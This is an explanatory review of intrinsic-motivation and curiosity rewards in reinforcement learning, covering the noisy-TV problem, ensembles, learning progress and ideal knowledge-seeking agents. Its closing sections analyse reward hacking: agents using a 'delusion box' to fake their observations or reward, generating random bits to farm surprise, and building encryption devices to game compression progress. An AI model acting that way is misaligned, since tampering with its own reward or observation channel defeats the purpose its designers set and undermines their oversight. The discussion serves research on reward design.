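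The networks in these tests were small, with one or two layers of 32 or 64 units, and most of their inputs were positions and speeds. Hou and colleagues think Bayesian methods like this one take a lot of computation and are hard to scale to images.

### Asking several models

An ensemble of ordinary networks is a simpler substitute for a Bayesian one. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five forward models on the same agent's experience. Each model started with different random weights and saw a different random sample of the data. The intrinsic reward is the variance of their predictions:

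r_i = average over the models of ‖prediction − average prediction‖²

In a familiar corridor, all five models have learned to make the same prediction, so the reward is close to zero. In a new room their predictions differ, so the reward is higher. On a screen of random black-or-white pixels, each model eventually predicts 0.5 for every pixel. The reward is then zero because the predictions are identical, even though they are still wrong.

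Sekar and colleagues derive this reward from the identity for expected information gain. They treat the models as equally likely hypotheses and assume they all have the same fixed amount of noise. The subtracted term is then constant, so the agent maximises information gain by seeking high total uncertainty, which occurs where the models' predictions are far apart. They use the variance as a convenient measure of that distance. The derivation covers only what the agent learns about the average outcome. If two machines have the same average output but one is much more erratic, the agent gets no reward for finding out which.

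In Pathak and colleagues' tests, disagreement did about as well as prediction error in ordinary Atari games. It did better with sticky actions and in the Unity maze when it contained a television. In the handwritten-digit experiment, the disagreement reward fell to almost zero for both the predictable and the random pairs.

Disagreement also has the practical advantage of depending only on the models' predictions, so the agent can calculate how a small change to its action would change the reward without trying the action. Pathak and colleagues used this to train a real robot arm, which then touched or moved unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for a random policy and 1% for a prediction-error agent. But the prediction-error agent had to learn by trial and error, so much of the gap may come from the training method rather than the reward.

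The models in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys' movements aren't random, but they are so hard to predict that a prediction-error agent could play with them forever. An agent that uses an ensemble would lose interest in the keys if its models all settled on the same poor average, but it wouldn't have learned how the keys move. The same might happen to an agent with a noise filter.

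Noise also makes the models disagree until their predictions settle. This may be why a television showing random photographs trapped the ensemble agent in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' video game tests, although the agent had coped with random numbers in MiniGrid.

### Planning to be uncertain

With most curiosity rewards, the agent learns that something was novel only after seeing it, when it is already a little less novel. Sekar and colleagues' agent, Plan2Explore, estimates novelty in advance. Its world model simulates many possible futures in compressed form, and the agent trains its exploration policy inside these simulations. The reward for each imagined step is the disagreement among five small networks, so the agent can head for places where it expects to be uncertain.

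Sekar and colleagues let the agent explore with simulated bodies for a million steps without a task. They then revealed a task, such as standing, running or flipping, and trained a new policy entirely inside the world model. Across 20 tasks, the results came close to those of Dreamer, a similar agent that received the task rewards throughout.

This test is more informative than counting visited states, because an agent can't learn to do a flip inside its world model unless the model has captured something about how the body moves. However, the tasks were standard simulations with no added distractions, and Sekar and colleagues ran each one only three times.

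### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues' own method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), brings learning progress to agents that see images. It uses two networks:

1. The dynamics model, which is a forward model, predicts the next observation. The agent records the logarithm of its mean squared error.
2. The error model looks at the current observation and action, and predicts how large that logarithm would have been before the dynamics model's latest update. It learns this from a short queue of recent errors, with 100 or 128 entries in most of the experiments.
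3. The agent receives the difference as its intrinsic reward:

r_i = expected log error before the update − actual log error now

4. After a fixed number of steps, both networks train on the latest data and the cycle repeats.

On a screen of random black-or-white pixels, the mean squared error stays at 0.25 through every update, so the reward is zero once the error model has learned that value. In a corridor where the error drops from 0.25 to 0.025, the reward is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3.

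The agent could instead keep a copy of the old dynamics model and compare it directly with the new one. Hou and colleagues prefer an expected error because a single comparison can be negative even when the agent has learned something.

LPM and the aleatoric mapping agent both compare an error with an expected error, but LPM gives reward when the error is smaller than expected, and the aleatoric mapping agent when it is larger. Under LPM, the first step into an unfamiliar room could therefore earn a negative reward, because the dynamics model predicts badly there and the error model may not expect it. The agent would gain reward only after an update, if it is still in the room or returns to it. This didn't prevent exploration in Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward jumped when the agent entered a part of the game it hadn't seen before.

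A drawback of the logarithm is that reducing an error from 0.001 to 0.0001 also gives a reward of 2.3, so the agent is rewarded as much for improving an already excellent prediction as for correcting a bad one.

### How well it resists noise

Hou and colleagues first tested how quickly the reward stops responding to noise. In the digit experiment, LPM's rewards for predictable and random pairs were similar from the start and reached zero after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping agent took about 400 steps and rewarded the two kinds of pair differently until then.

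The clearest results come from the noisy MountainCar test in which inverse-dynamics features and RND lost so much coverage. The table shows every method's coverage, averaged over five runs. EDT and EME are newer methods that reward an agent for reaching states unlike others it has seen, using different measures of the distance between states.

| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
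|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

LPM lost the least coverage to noise, but four of the six other agents had higher coverage without noise, including the agent with inverse-dynamics features, which did worst with noise. LPM's lead of 6 percentage points over the ensemble under noise is also uncertain, because LPM's coverage had a standard deviation of 14.6 points across runs.

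The next test was a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 states to visit. EDT visited the most states in the noise-free version, with 1,276. LPM's average over all versions of the maze implies about 1,269 for that version, which is practically a tie. LPM led with 1,434 when one wall showed static, and with 1,340 when standing idle brought up a random photograph. Oddly, LPM covered more of the maze with noise than without. Hou and colleagues don't explain this, and it suggests that small differences between methods in this maze don't mean much.

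LPM also had the best score in four of six comparisons on three Atari games, each played with and without photographs that appeared when the agent did nothing. The photographs lowered LPM's score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and hardly changed it in Ms. Pac-Man. EME scored best in Space Invaders without the photographs, but its score fell to zero when they were added. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score meaningfully within 20 million steps, while RND took at least twice as long.

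### What the theorem proves

Hou and colleagues also try to show mathematically that LPM rewards information gain. In the abstract, Hou and colleagues call the reward "a monotone indicator" of information gain, which would mean that a more informative observation always earns more. Their theorem proves something weaker:

r_i ≥ information gain ÷ c

where c is a positive constant. The theorem also shows that, under certain conditions, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

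Suppose c = 1, and two observations have information gains of 1 bit and 2 bits. The theorem allows rewards of 5 for the first and 2 for the second, in which case the agent would prefer the less informative one. Although the theorem guarantees a high reward for observations that teach the agent a lot, it doesn't prevent observations that teach it very little from also earning a high reward, which is the failure a curiosity reward most needs to avoid.

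The theorem also describes an idealised reward, which averages over all the agent's prior beliefs and, unlike the reward the two networks compute, can never be negative. The case for LPM therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

### Conditional Information Gain

Plan2Explore has a different weakness because it scores each imagined step separately. A plan that visits the same puzzling junction five times earns the full reward five times, although the later visits would teach the agent little. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, May 2026) addresses this with a reward called Conditional Information Gain. The reward is based on the fact that a whole plan's information gain is the sum of the information each step adds beyond what the earlier steps provide.

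Joseph and colleagues use the same ensemble as Plan2Explore, and reward each step t of a plan with

r_t = log( K + n − E )

Here K is the disagreement among the models at that step, and n is an allowance for noise, which the method estimates from the ensemble's remaining errors. E is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the plan already explain. The method finds E by checking whether the models disagree in the same pattern at different steps. If one model predicts too high at two steps and another predicts too low at both, data from one step will probably also resolve the disagreement at the other.

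With a single earlier step, E = b² ÷ (a + n), where a is the disagreement at that step and b is the overlap between that step and the new one. Suppose the disagreement is 9 at both steps and n = 1. If the steps don't overlap, b = 0, and the reward for the second step is log 10, or 2.3. If the plan returns to the same place, b = 9 and E = 8.1, so the reward for the second step is log 1.9, or 0.64. Plan2Explore would reward both visits equally.

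The formula is still an approximation. With five models, the agent is uncertain only about which model is right, which is at most 2.3 bits of uncertainty. A single imagined observation could remove all of it and leave nothing to reward for the rest of the plan. Joseph and colleagues avoid this by adding up the disagreement over all the features instead of tracking each one separately. When they left this step out, a simulated four-legged robot's coverage of a maze stopped growing early in training. With this step included, however, the formula gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true information gain.

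### Twelve tasks, five of them noisy

The researchers compared the method with six others on twelve tasks, with five runs each and no task reward. Six tasks used MiniGrid's rooms and doors, and six used simulated robots that walked through a maze or handled objects. In five tasks, the agent could trigger noise. In two of the MiniGrid tasks, for example, the floor changed to new random colours each time the agent used the "drop" action.

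In the three noisy MiniGrid tasks, RND, the intrinsic curiosity module and the other methods that didn't use an ensemble hardly ever succeeded. Only Conditional Information Gain and Plan2Explore kept succeeding, and Conditional Information Gain did better in each task. An ensemble wasn't always enough, since a method that multiplied Plan2Explore's reward by a bonus for states new to the current episode also stopped succeeding almost entirely.

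These are good results against action-triggered noise, but random colours are probably easy for an ensemble, because its models can quickly converge on predicting an average colour. Joseph and colleagues didn't test noise as complicated as the photographs used by Mavor-Parker and colleagues.

The new method also had the best overall score across the twelve tasks, though it didn't do best on every task. It succeeded about ten times as often as Plan2Explore in a row of seven rooms without noise. Its advantage was also large in a task with three movable cubes, where a robot arm can easily spend most of its plan moving without moving a cube. Plan2Explore and RND tried everything sooner in a simple scene with a drawer, a window and a few other objects. The multiplied reward that had failed in MiniGrid did best in a noisy button puzzle, and the researchers don't know why.

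Rewarding learning fell furthest behind in a noise-free maze with locked doors, hidden keys and balls blocking the way. APT, which rewards the agent for reaching states far from others it has recently visited, succeeded about twice as often. It is a form of state-entropy maximisation, which means spreading visits as evenly as possible over all the states the agent can reach. Joseph and colleagues think APT worked because the maze requires the agent to reach many scattered objects.

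Spreading out worked poorly in most of the other MiniGrid tasks. One method covered the rooms more evenly than almost any other and still had among the fewest successes everywhere. APT was also inefficient in the noise-free button puzzle, where it pressed the buttons roughly ten times as often as Conditional Information Gain to reach about as many configurations. When the agent could change the floor colours in the maze with the locked doors, APT's successes fell to almost zero.

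## Would a more capable agent stop chasing noise?

Most of the agents that got stuck had fairly small networks and planned only a short way ahead, if they planned at all. A more capable agent would model its surroundings better and plan further ahead, but whether it would stop chasing noise depends on the reward it maximises.

### Better predictors with the same rewards

A more capable agent will still chase noise if its reward is prediction error. Even with a perfect forward model, its average reward equals the entropy of the transition, so it keeps earning reward by watching a television that shows random images.

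A more capable agent would stop getting rewards from things that are complicated but predictable. With a good enough memory and model, it could learn the scrambled order of the button's 256 images, or work out where the banks in Bank Heist will reappear. Only true randomness would keep rewarding it. An agent that plans well would also be better at finding the richest source of randomness and staying there, whereas one that plans badly might wander off by accident.

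Exact visit counts have the same weakness however capable the agent is, because a screen of 200 random pixels practically never repeats. Pseudo-counts, however, depend on how well the density model generalises. Suppose the model is trained on n frames of static and estimates separately how often each pixel is black. Training on one more frame multiplies that frame's probability by only about 1 + 200/n, which gives a pseudo-count of about n/200. After 20,000 frames, even a picture the agent has never seen has a pseudo-count of about 100, and a bonus of 1/√N has fallen to 0.1. A density model that only memorised pictures would still give each new one a pseudo-count near zero.

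A capable agent that uses random network distillation (RND) might lose its curiosity altogether, because its predictor could learn to copy the random target network perfectly. Burda and colleagues point out that designers can choose a target that the predictor is able to represent, so that none of the error comes from the predictor being too simple. But this also makes it possible for training to produce a perfect predictor.

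Suppose the target network only multiplied each of a screen's 7,056 pixels by a fixed weight and added up the results. A good learner could work out all the weights from 7,056 sufficiently different screens, and its prediction error would then be zero in every room of the game, even those it had never entered. Real target networks have several layers and are much harder to work out, but they also have a finite number of weights.

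Burda and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which the correct answer is zero for every screen. The prediction error can still work as an exploration bonus, because an ordinary network learns to output zero only on screens like those it has trained on. A more capable learner would learn to output zero for every screen after seeing only a few, and the bonus would disappear.

The experiment with handwritten digits produced no perfect predictor, which is reasonable evidence about the networks tested but weak evidence about much better learners. If an agent's bonus vanished everywhere, it wouldn't chase noise, but it would also have no reason to explore.

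### An ideal agent that seeks entropy

Theorists also study ideal agents with unlimited computing power to tell whether a problem comes from the reward or from a weak learner. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with a hypothesis for every environment that a computer program could produce. Each hypothesis gets an initial weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments start with more weight. AIXI then updates the weights after every observation and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, a calculation that no real computer can do exactly.

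Even AIXI can explore too little, because it gathers information only when it expects this to increase its reward. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, demonstrated this with a small simulated agent of the same general kind. The agent initially believed that the squares next to it were probably traps, where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It would lose only 1 point per step by waiting, so it stayed in the corner for the whole simulation and never found out that there were no traps.

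Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an ideal agent whose only goal is to explore its world. It predicts each observation x by averaging over its hypotheses:

ξ(x) = Σ w(h) · p(x | h)

Here w(h) is the current weight of hypothesis h, and p(x | h) is the probability of x if h is true. The agent's reward for observing x is −log ξ(x), the surprisal of x under its overall prediction. Since the average surprisal is the entropy, researchers call this an entropy-seeking agent. A second version uses the reward −ξ(x), which also favours improbable observations but has an upper limit.

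Surprisal is a sensible choice if nothing in the world is random. All of the agent's uncertainty is then epistemic, so entropy and expected information gain are equal. Suppose a lever always opens the same door, and the agent thinks the left and right doors are equally likely. The outcome of pulling the lever has an entropy of 1 bit, and seeing it teaches the agent 1 bit.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the guarantee that, in any deterministic environment a program could produce, the value of the agent's policy eventually approaches the best possible value. The guarantee doesn't extend to random environments, where noise distracts the agent. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that the 2011 agent may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned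 television forever. Unlimited computing power therefore doesn't solve the noisy-TV problem for an agent that maximises surprisal.

### An ideal agent that seeks information

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, changed the reward to information gain. They named the new agent KL-KSA, short for Kullback–Leibler knowledge-seeking agent. Its expected reward for an action is

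Σ w(h) · D(p_h ‖ ξ)

where p_h is the set of probabilities that hypothesis h gives to the possible observations. The divergence D measures how far these are from the agent's overall prediction ξ. If all the remaining hypotheses treat the television as uniformly random, they all make the same prediction, so every divergence is zero. The agent expects no reward from watching, however much entropy the static has.

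Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA doesn't treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. AIXI generally doesn't learn to predict those results, according to Leike and Hutter, although it does learn how much reward its own policy will bring.

A third result is that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. Orseau points out in the interview that an agent rewarded for accurate predictions might jump into a hole where it could predict perfectly, because every observation there is the same whatever it does. KL-KSA has no incentive to do this, since it would have nothing left to learn in the hole.

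Noise also can't keep rewarding such an agent forever. If the agent starts with 100 equally likely hypotheses, its uncertainty is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and it can't expect to gain more information than this in total. An entropy-seeking agent has no such limit, since each new frame of static brings more surprisal.

These results assume that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses, which Aslanides calls the only strong assumption in the set-up. The assumption is fairly mild for an agent that considers every computable environment, including random ones, but such an agent also has to update all of its beliefs correctly and plan perfectly.

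### Hooked on noise

Aslanides tested small versions of these agents in a 10 × 10 maze. An agent could see only whether there were walls on the four neighbouring squares, and it planned six steps ahead by simulating 600 possible futures. In one test, called "hooked on noise", a square next to the starting position produced random observations. There were so many possible observations that each one was less probable than anything the agent expected to find elsewhere.

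Both versions of the entropy-seeking agent stayed at the noisy square and stopped exploring. The information-seeking agent explored normally. The test was easy in one respect, because watching the square couldn't change the agent's beliefs. The agent never had to learn that the observations were random, as it would with a new television.

Another test had no special source of noise. One square contained a dispenser that gave 100 points on 75% of visits, but the agents ignored the points and followed only their intrinsic rewards. The table shows the average percentage of reachable squares that each agent visited in 200 steps, with the standard deviation over 50 runs.

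| Intrinsic reward | Agent knows the maze but not where the dispenser is | Agent has to learn about each square separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Entropy, using −ξ | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Entropy, using −log ξ | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

In the first version of the test, the agents had nothing left to learn after finding the dispenser. The entropy-seeking agents stayed there because its payouts were the only thing they couldn't predict. No action had any value for the information-seeking agent, so it moved at random and visited a few more squares, which partly explains its higher score in that column.

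In the second version, each unvisited square gave the information-seeking agent a reason to keep exploring. Ignoring noise accounted for only part of its lead. Surprisal has no upper limit, and Aslanides thinks this hurt the planning method, which requires a known range of possible rewards. This would explain why the −log ξ agent did worse than the −ξ agent.

The entropy-seeking agents collected more points than an agent that was trying to collect them, because the only source of noise was also the only source of points. Aslanides had no good explanation for the points-seeking agent's poor result. As in Bank Heist, the score would have been a misleading measure of how well the stuck agents were exploring.

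### Streams that only look random

Even in this tiny world, calculating information gain exactly took a lot of computing time. That time grows quadratically with the number of hypotheses. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) calculate in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that a 6 × 6 grid with only two kinds of square has about 70 billion possible layouts. The agent that learned about each square separately used a shortcut.

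Leike and Hutter prove that a program can approximate the policy of the ideal agent, KL-KSA, as closely as desired, but only by producing a series of answers that eventually settles down, without ever indicating when the current answer is good enough. Any real agent therefore has to work with limited computing power and approximate beliefs.

This matters when something looks random but isn't. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short random number, called a seed, into a long stream that looks random. Suppose a television gets its static from such a program, with a 128-bit seed. The ideal information-seeking agent would compare the first frame of 33,600 pixels with the frames every possible seed would produce. Almost certainly, only one seed would match. The agent would have gained about 128 bits of information, plus a little for identifying the program. It could then predict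 every later frame, so it would lose interest. The ideal entropy-seeking agent would lose interest just as quickly.

A real agent can't test all the seeds. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them, so testing a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years. Unless the agent finds a weakness in the generator, the static stays as surprising to it as true noise.

An agent rewarded for prediction error would therefore keep watching, while one rewarded for learning progress would leave because its error never fell. An agent rewarded for approximate information gain could do either, depending on the approximation. If it decides that the static is random, it leaves. But if it has read the generator's code, it knows that there is a seed to find and may still have 128 bits of uncertainty about it, so it might keep watching in the hope of resolving them. More frames wouldn't help, because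 the first frame already contained enough information to identify the seed and the agent lacks only the computing power to use it.

*Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) lists generators whose output looks random to various kinds of limited observer, such as programs with little memory. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines randomness relative to an observer with limited computing time. It divides the information in data into time-bounded entropy, which remains unpredictable within that limit, and epiplexity, which is the structure the observer can detect within it. Raising the limit can change which parts of the data count as random. A more capable agent should therefore mistake fewer patterns for noise, although it may still miss some.

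Limited agents may also lack the right hypothesis. Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, but the coin is fair. A run of heads moves its beliefs towards 60%, and a run of tails moves them back. Whenever the two hypotheses are equally likely again, the agent expects to gain about 0.03 bits from the next flip. This happens less and less often but never stops, so the coin can keep attracting the agent indefinitely. If one of the two hypotheses had been true, the agent could have expected to gain at most 1 bit in total.

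More capability would help here. An agent with a wider range of hypotheses would include the fair-coin hypothesis and eventually settle on it. More capability should also help with many failures in approximate methods, such as an ensemble whose models keep disagreeing about random photographs.

### A wall of random tiles

Even a perfect information-seeking agent can spend its time on trivia. Suppose a wall has a million tiles, each painted with one of 16 patterns chosen at random. The patterns never change. The agent knows all this, but not which tile has which pattern.

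When the agent first looks at a tile, the probability it assigns to the correct pattern rises from 1/16 to 1. The information gain is log₂ 16, or 4 bits, so the whole wall provides 4 million bits. This isn't noise in the sense used in the proof about KL-KSA, because the agent learns something permanent about its world and could correctly predict the pattern on any tile it returned to. But the wall consists of fixed random detail, so the agent learns nothing from one tile about any other tile, or about anything else.

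If the agent is also unsure which of 16 equally likely laws governs how objects move, finding out is worth 4 bits as well. Information gain depends only on how the probabilities of the hypotheses change, so a law that explains the movement of every object counts for no more than the pattern on one tile. If the experiment to identify the law takes 50 steps, the agent could gain 200 bits from the wall in the same time. The agent therefore does best by finishing the wall first, unless knowing the law would help it gather information faster.

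The agent earns less from regular things than from irregular ones. A second wall might repeat the same ten tiles along its whole length. The agent would gain 40 bits from the first ten, and a little more from confirming that they repeat. It could then predict the rest of the wall, so looking at it would earn nothing. Once the agent discovers a general rule, it gets no more reward from anything the rule predicts, but it can still get the full reward from each random detail it hasn't looked at.

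The experiments in the maze show a mild form of this behaviour. In one run that Aslanides and colleagues describe, the information-seeking agent walked past the dispenser, discovered more than 90% of the maze, and then continued to gain information from squares it had already visited. It estimated the chance of a payout separately for each square. After n visits to an empty square, it put the probability that the square was empty at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten visits and 99% after a hundred, so there was always slightly more to learn. This thoroughness is a strength in a test of exploration, but the reward would encourage it equally on the wall.

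AIXI's preference for simple hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. An agent with this preference might at first expect the tiles to follow a short rule and gain less from each one. But after enough irregular tiles, it will conclude that there is probably no rule, and each new tile will again be worth about 4 bits.

A stronger reply is that general knowledge helps an agent gather details. An agent that plans far enough ahead might study optics to build a telescope that lets it look at more tiles per minute. It would learn optics quite well, but only as far as this helped it collect more information. Whether it learned any deep facts would depend on how useful they were for this purpose and how far ahead it planned.

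In the interview, Orseau said his impression was that the 2013 agent would probably not focus on one source of information for too long, and might explore the rest of its environment before coming back. If he is right, the agent would sometimes leave the wall, but it still wouldn't value information about a law of motion more than information about a tile.

Designers could also limit how much time an agent spends on curiosity. An ideal agent called BayesExp normally pursues its task, and seeks information only when the expected gain is above a threshold that falls over time. Leike and Hutter describe a proof that the share of its steps spent exploring shrinks towards zero. The wall couldn't distract it forever, but an unexplored wall would offer enough information to start a burst of exploration, even if the tiles were irrelevant to the task.

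Rewarding epiplexity might be a more direct solution, because uniformly random data has almost none. A model as simple as "every pattern is equally likely" already describes the wall about as briefly as possible, so there is no structure left to find. An agent rewarded for the amount of new structure it found would get almost nothing from the wall, and could get more from a law of motion. But structure would be hard to measure while the agent is still learning, since it can't know in advance whether a better model would find a pattern.

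An agent rewarded for finding structure could still spend its time on something unimportant. Someone could invent a railway with thousands of stations and write a timetable for it, with consistent rules for connections, holidays and repairs. The agent could study that timetable for years without learning anything about real trains.

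## Would a curious agent manufacture its own surprises?

A capable agent could make its own noisy screen or wall of random tiles instead of searching for one. The channel button in the Unity maze was a simple version of this. An agent that understood its own hardware might go further and take over the signal between its camera and its learning algorithm.

### A box between the agent and the world

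Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this possibility with a hypothetical device called a delusion box. At each step, the agent's action has two parts. One acts on the world as usual. The other is a program, d, which the box runs on the next observation before the agent receives it:

what the agent observes = d(what the world sends)

At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can choose any program, such as one that always outputs a blank screen.

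Ring and Orseau compare four ideal agents modelled on AIXI. All four have unlimited computing power and differ mainly in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | How it would use the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation | To show the maximum reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, judged by its observations | To show the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
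| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | To show something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How improbable its observations have been, at a fixed time in the future | It would mostly leave the box alone |

The reward-seeking agent has to weigh a certain trick against an uncertain one, because it doesn't know at first that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box earns 1 if it exists and might earn nothing otherwise, so the attempt is worth at least P. Acting honestly earns r̄ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

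P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If the agent's average honest reward is 0.5, this happens at a probability of about 0.67. If that average is 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as sure as it needs to be.

The goal-seeking agent chooses the box at a much lower probability, because success loses half its value with each step of delay. If a single fake observation would satisfy the goal and reaching it without the box takes ten steps, the agent prefers the box when its probability exceeds 1 in 512.

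A prediction-seeking agent makes mistakes when it predicts real observations. It can discover that it has a box for altering its observations long before it has worked out the rest of its world. From then on, it does best by using the box to replace its observations with a sequence it already knows, so it no longer sees the world. A reward-seeking agent can fake only its reward and still see everything else.

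### Why the knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone

The knowledge-seeking agent maximises −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the probability its initial beliefs gave to its whole history of observations, h. It is therefore an entropy-seeking agent. In a deterministic world, an improbable history is one that has ruled out many hypotheses.

Suppose the agent starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, all of which include a delusion box. If it programs the box to show a blank screen, every hypothesis predicts one, so ρ(h) stays at 1 and the agent's score stays at −1. If it observes the world instead, and each observation rules out half the remaining hypotheses, ten observations reduce ρ(h) to 1/1,024 and raise the score to about −0.001.

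Orseau's intuition for this, in the interview with Muehlhauser, was that rewards are easy to fake, but an agent can't add new knowledge to its environment because it already knows whatever it would add. Orseau thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

The supporting argument is fairly informal. Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" backed by "arguments", and reserve "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. They claim only that the knowledge-seeking agent won't use the box consistently. The claim is also about an agent that already knows which world it is in, although its score still depends on the beliefs of one that doesn't. They expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way.

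Part of the argument holds whether or not the agent knows its world. The box runs a fixed program on each observation from the world, and a fixed program can't add entropy. If the next observation has 3 bits of entropy, the rewritten one has at most 3 bits, whichever program the agent picks.

### Adding a source of random bits

That reasoning fails if the box can use random bits. Suppose a hardware random number generator supplies 8 bits at each step, and the agent programs the box to pick one of 256 images with them. The agent can't predict which image will appear, even though it chose the program.

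All of Ring and Orseau's possible worlds are deterministic programs, so they have no true randomness. In these worlds, the generator's output is a long, fixed sequence that the agent doesn't know at the start, and there is a possible world for every sequence. Each image rules out 255 of every 256 of these worlds, so formally the agent is learning which world it lives in.

| What the agent does for ten steps | ρ(h) afterwards |
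|---|---|
| Has the box show a blank screen | 1 |
| Looks at the world | 1/1,024 |
| Has the box show random images | About 1 in 10²⁴ |

The agent's score can never rise above zero, so the last two rows differ by only about 0.001, but a maximiser chooses the higher score however small the difference. In this example, looking at the world also stops raising the score after ten steps, when only one hypothesis about it is left, while the generator keeps making the history less probable. The knowledge-seeking agent would therefore use the box.

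A curious agent would manufacture its own surprises even if it knew its world completely, including every image the generator was about to produce. Ring and Orseau give that knowledge to the part of the agent that plans, but they still calculate the score from the agent's initial beliefs, under which each image is a surprise.

Orseau accepted much of this in the interview, saying that one could well regard the 2011 agent's attraction to noise as self-delusion. The 2013 information-seeking agent would eventually ignore the generator. So Orseau's claim that knowledge can't be faked is plausible if knowledge is measured by information gain, but doesn't hold if it is measured by improbability.

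Random bits undermine a second argument in the paper. Ring and Orseau point out that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can collect the maximum reward forever as long as nothing changes its code, so it only has to survive. They argue that a curious agent, such as one that earns 1 whenever it predicts its next observation wrongly, also needs something to be surprised by. But with 256 equally likely images, this agent would predict wrongly 255 times out of 256 on average, so it could earn nearly the maximum reward just by staying intact and keeping its generator running.

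Agents with cruder rewards can benefit from a box that generates no randomness of its own. Suppose one camera pixel flickers randomly between black and white, adding 0.25 to the average squared prediction error. If the box copies that pixel across a screen of 33,600 pixels, the picture still has only 1 bit of entropy, but the average error rises to 8,400. A box could also run a pseudorandom program too complicated for the agent's forward model to imitate.

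Even an agent rewarded for information gain can have a reason to manufacture its own surprises, depending on which information counts. A shuffled deck of 52 cards has about 226 bits of entropy. An agent rewarded only for learning how the world works gains nothing by looking through the deck once it knows that the shuffling is fair. But if the reward also covers beliefs about the current state of the world, such as the order of the cards, the agent gains about 226 bits by looking and can gain them again by reshuffling, without needing a delusion box.

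### Encrypted data

Rewarding compression is one way to avoid rewarding random detail. In Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), data is interesting while a learner with limited computing power is finding shorter ways to describe it. The agent's reward is the number of bits it saves by finding a shorter way to store what it has already seen.

This compression progress gives no reward for memorising a tile from the wall of random tiles, because the agent still has to store the tile's 4 bits. A law of motion that saves 1 bit on each of a million recorded movements gives a reward of nearly a million bits. Compression progress therefore rewards general laws more than isolated facts, whereas information gain does not.

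Schmidhuber presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI that The New Atlantis (2009) covered. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected in the question session. According to his account in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the text of a 2016 talk, he agreed that science helps to compress observations, but said an agent would earn far more reward by building a device that encrypts a stream of 1s and 0s and later reveals the key.

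Suppose a device encrypts a million 1s with a random 128-bit key. An agent that can't break the cipher needs about a million bits to store the ciphertext. Once the device reveals the key, the agent can instead store "a million 1s, encrypted with this key". That takes 128 bits for the key and perhaps a few thousand to describe the cipher, so the agent saves more than 99% of the storage.

The agent has learned one 128-bit number that is useless for anything else. Its reward depends on the length of the stream, which it can choose, and it can start again with a new key at any time. It doesn't need the device to reveal the key. It could find a 30-bit key itself in about a billion guesses, and it could set the difficulty to suit its computing power.

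An ideal compressor with unlimited computing power would find any key as soon as it had seen enough of the stream, so it would get no reward from the later reveal. But Schmidhuber's proposal is explicitly about limited learners, and for them the objection seems correct. The objection doesn't establish that such an agent would think of the device, or that building one would take fewer resources than doing science. Yudkowsky's purpose was to show how easily people overlook the true maximum of a goal they have written down.

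In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) credits a colleague named Rayhawk with the related point that not everything interesting under Schmidhuber's definition is interesting to people.

A newer version of the theory doesn't remove the problem. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) want an agent to judge in advance which data is worth studying. They prove that expected future progress falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough. By this rule, an encrypted stream that has long resisted compression would look unpromising. But an agent that built the device knows that the key is coming, which is better evidence than the stream's past.

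Herrmann and Schmidhuber also say that new data is most interesting when it lets the agent describe what it has already stored more briefly. An agent with an encrypted stream in memory can describe that stream more briefly once it has the key.

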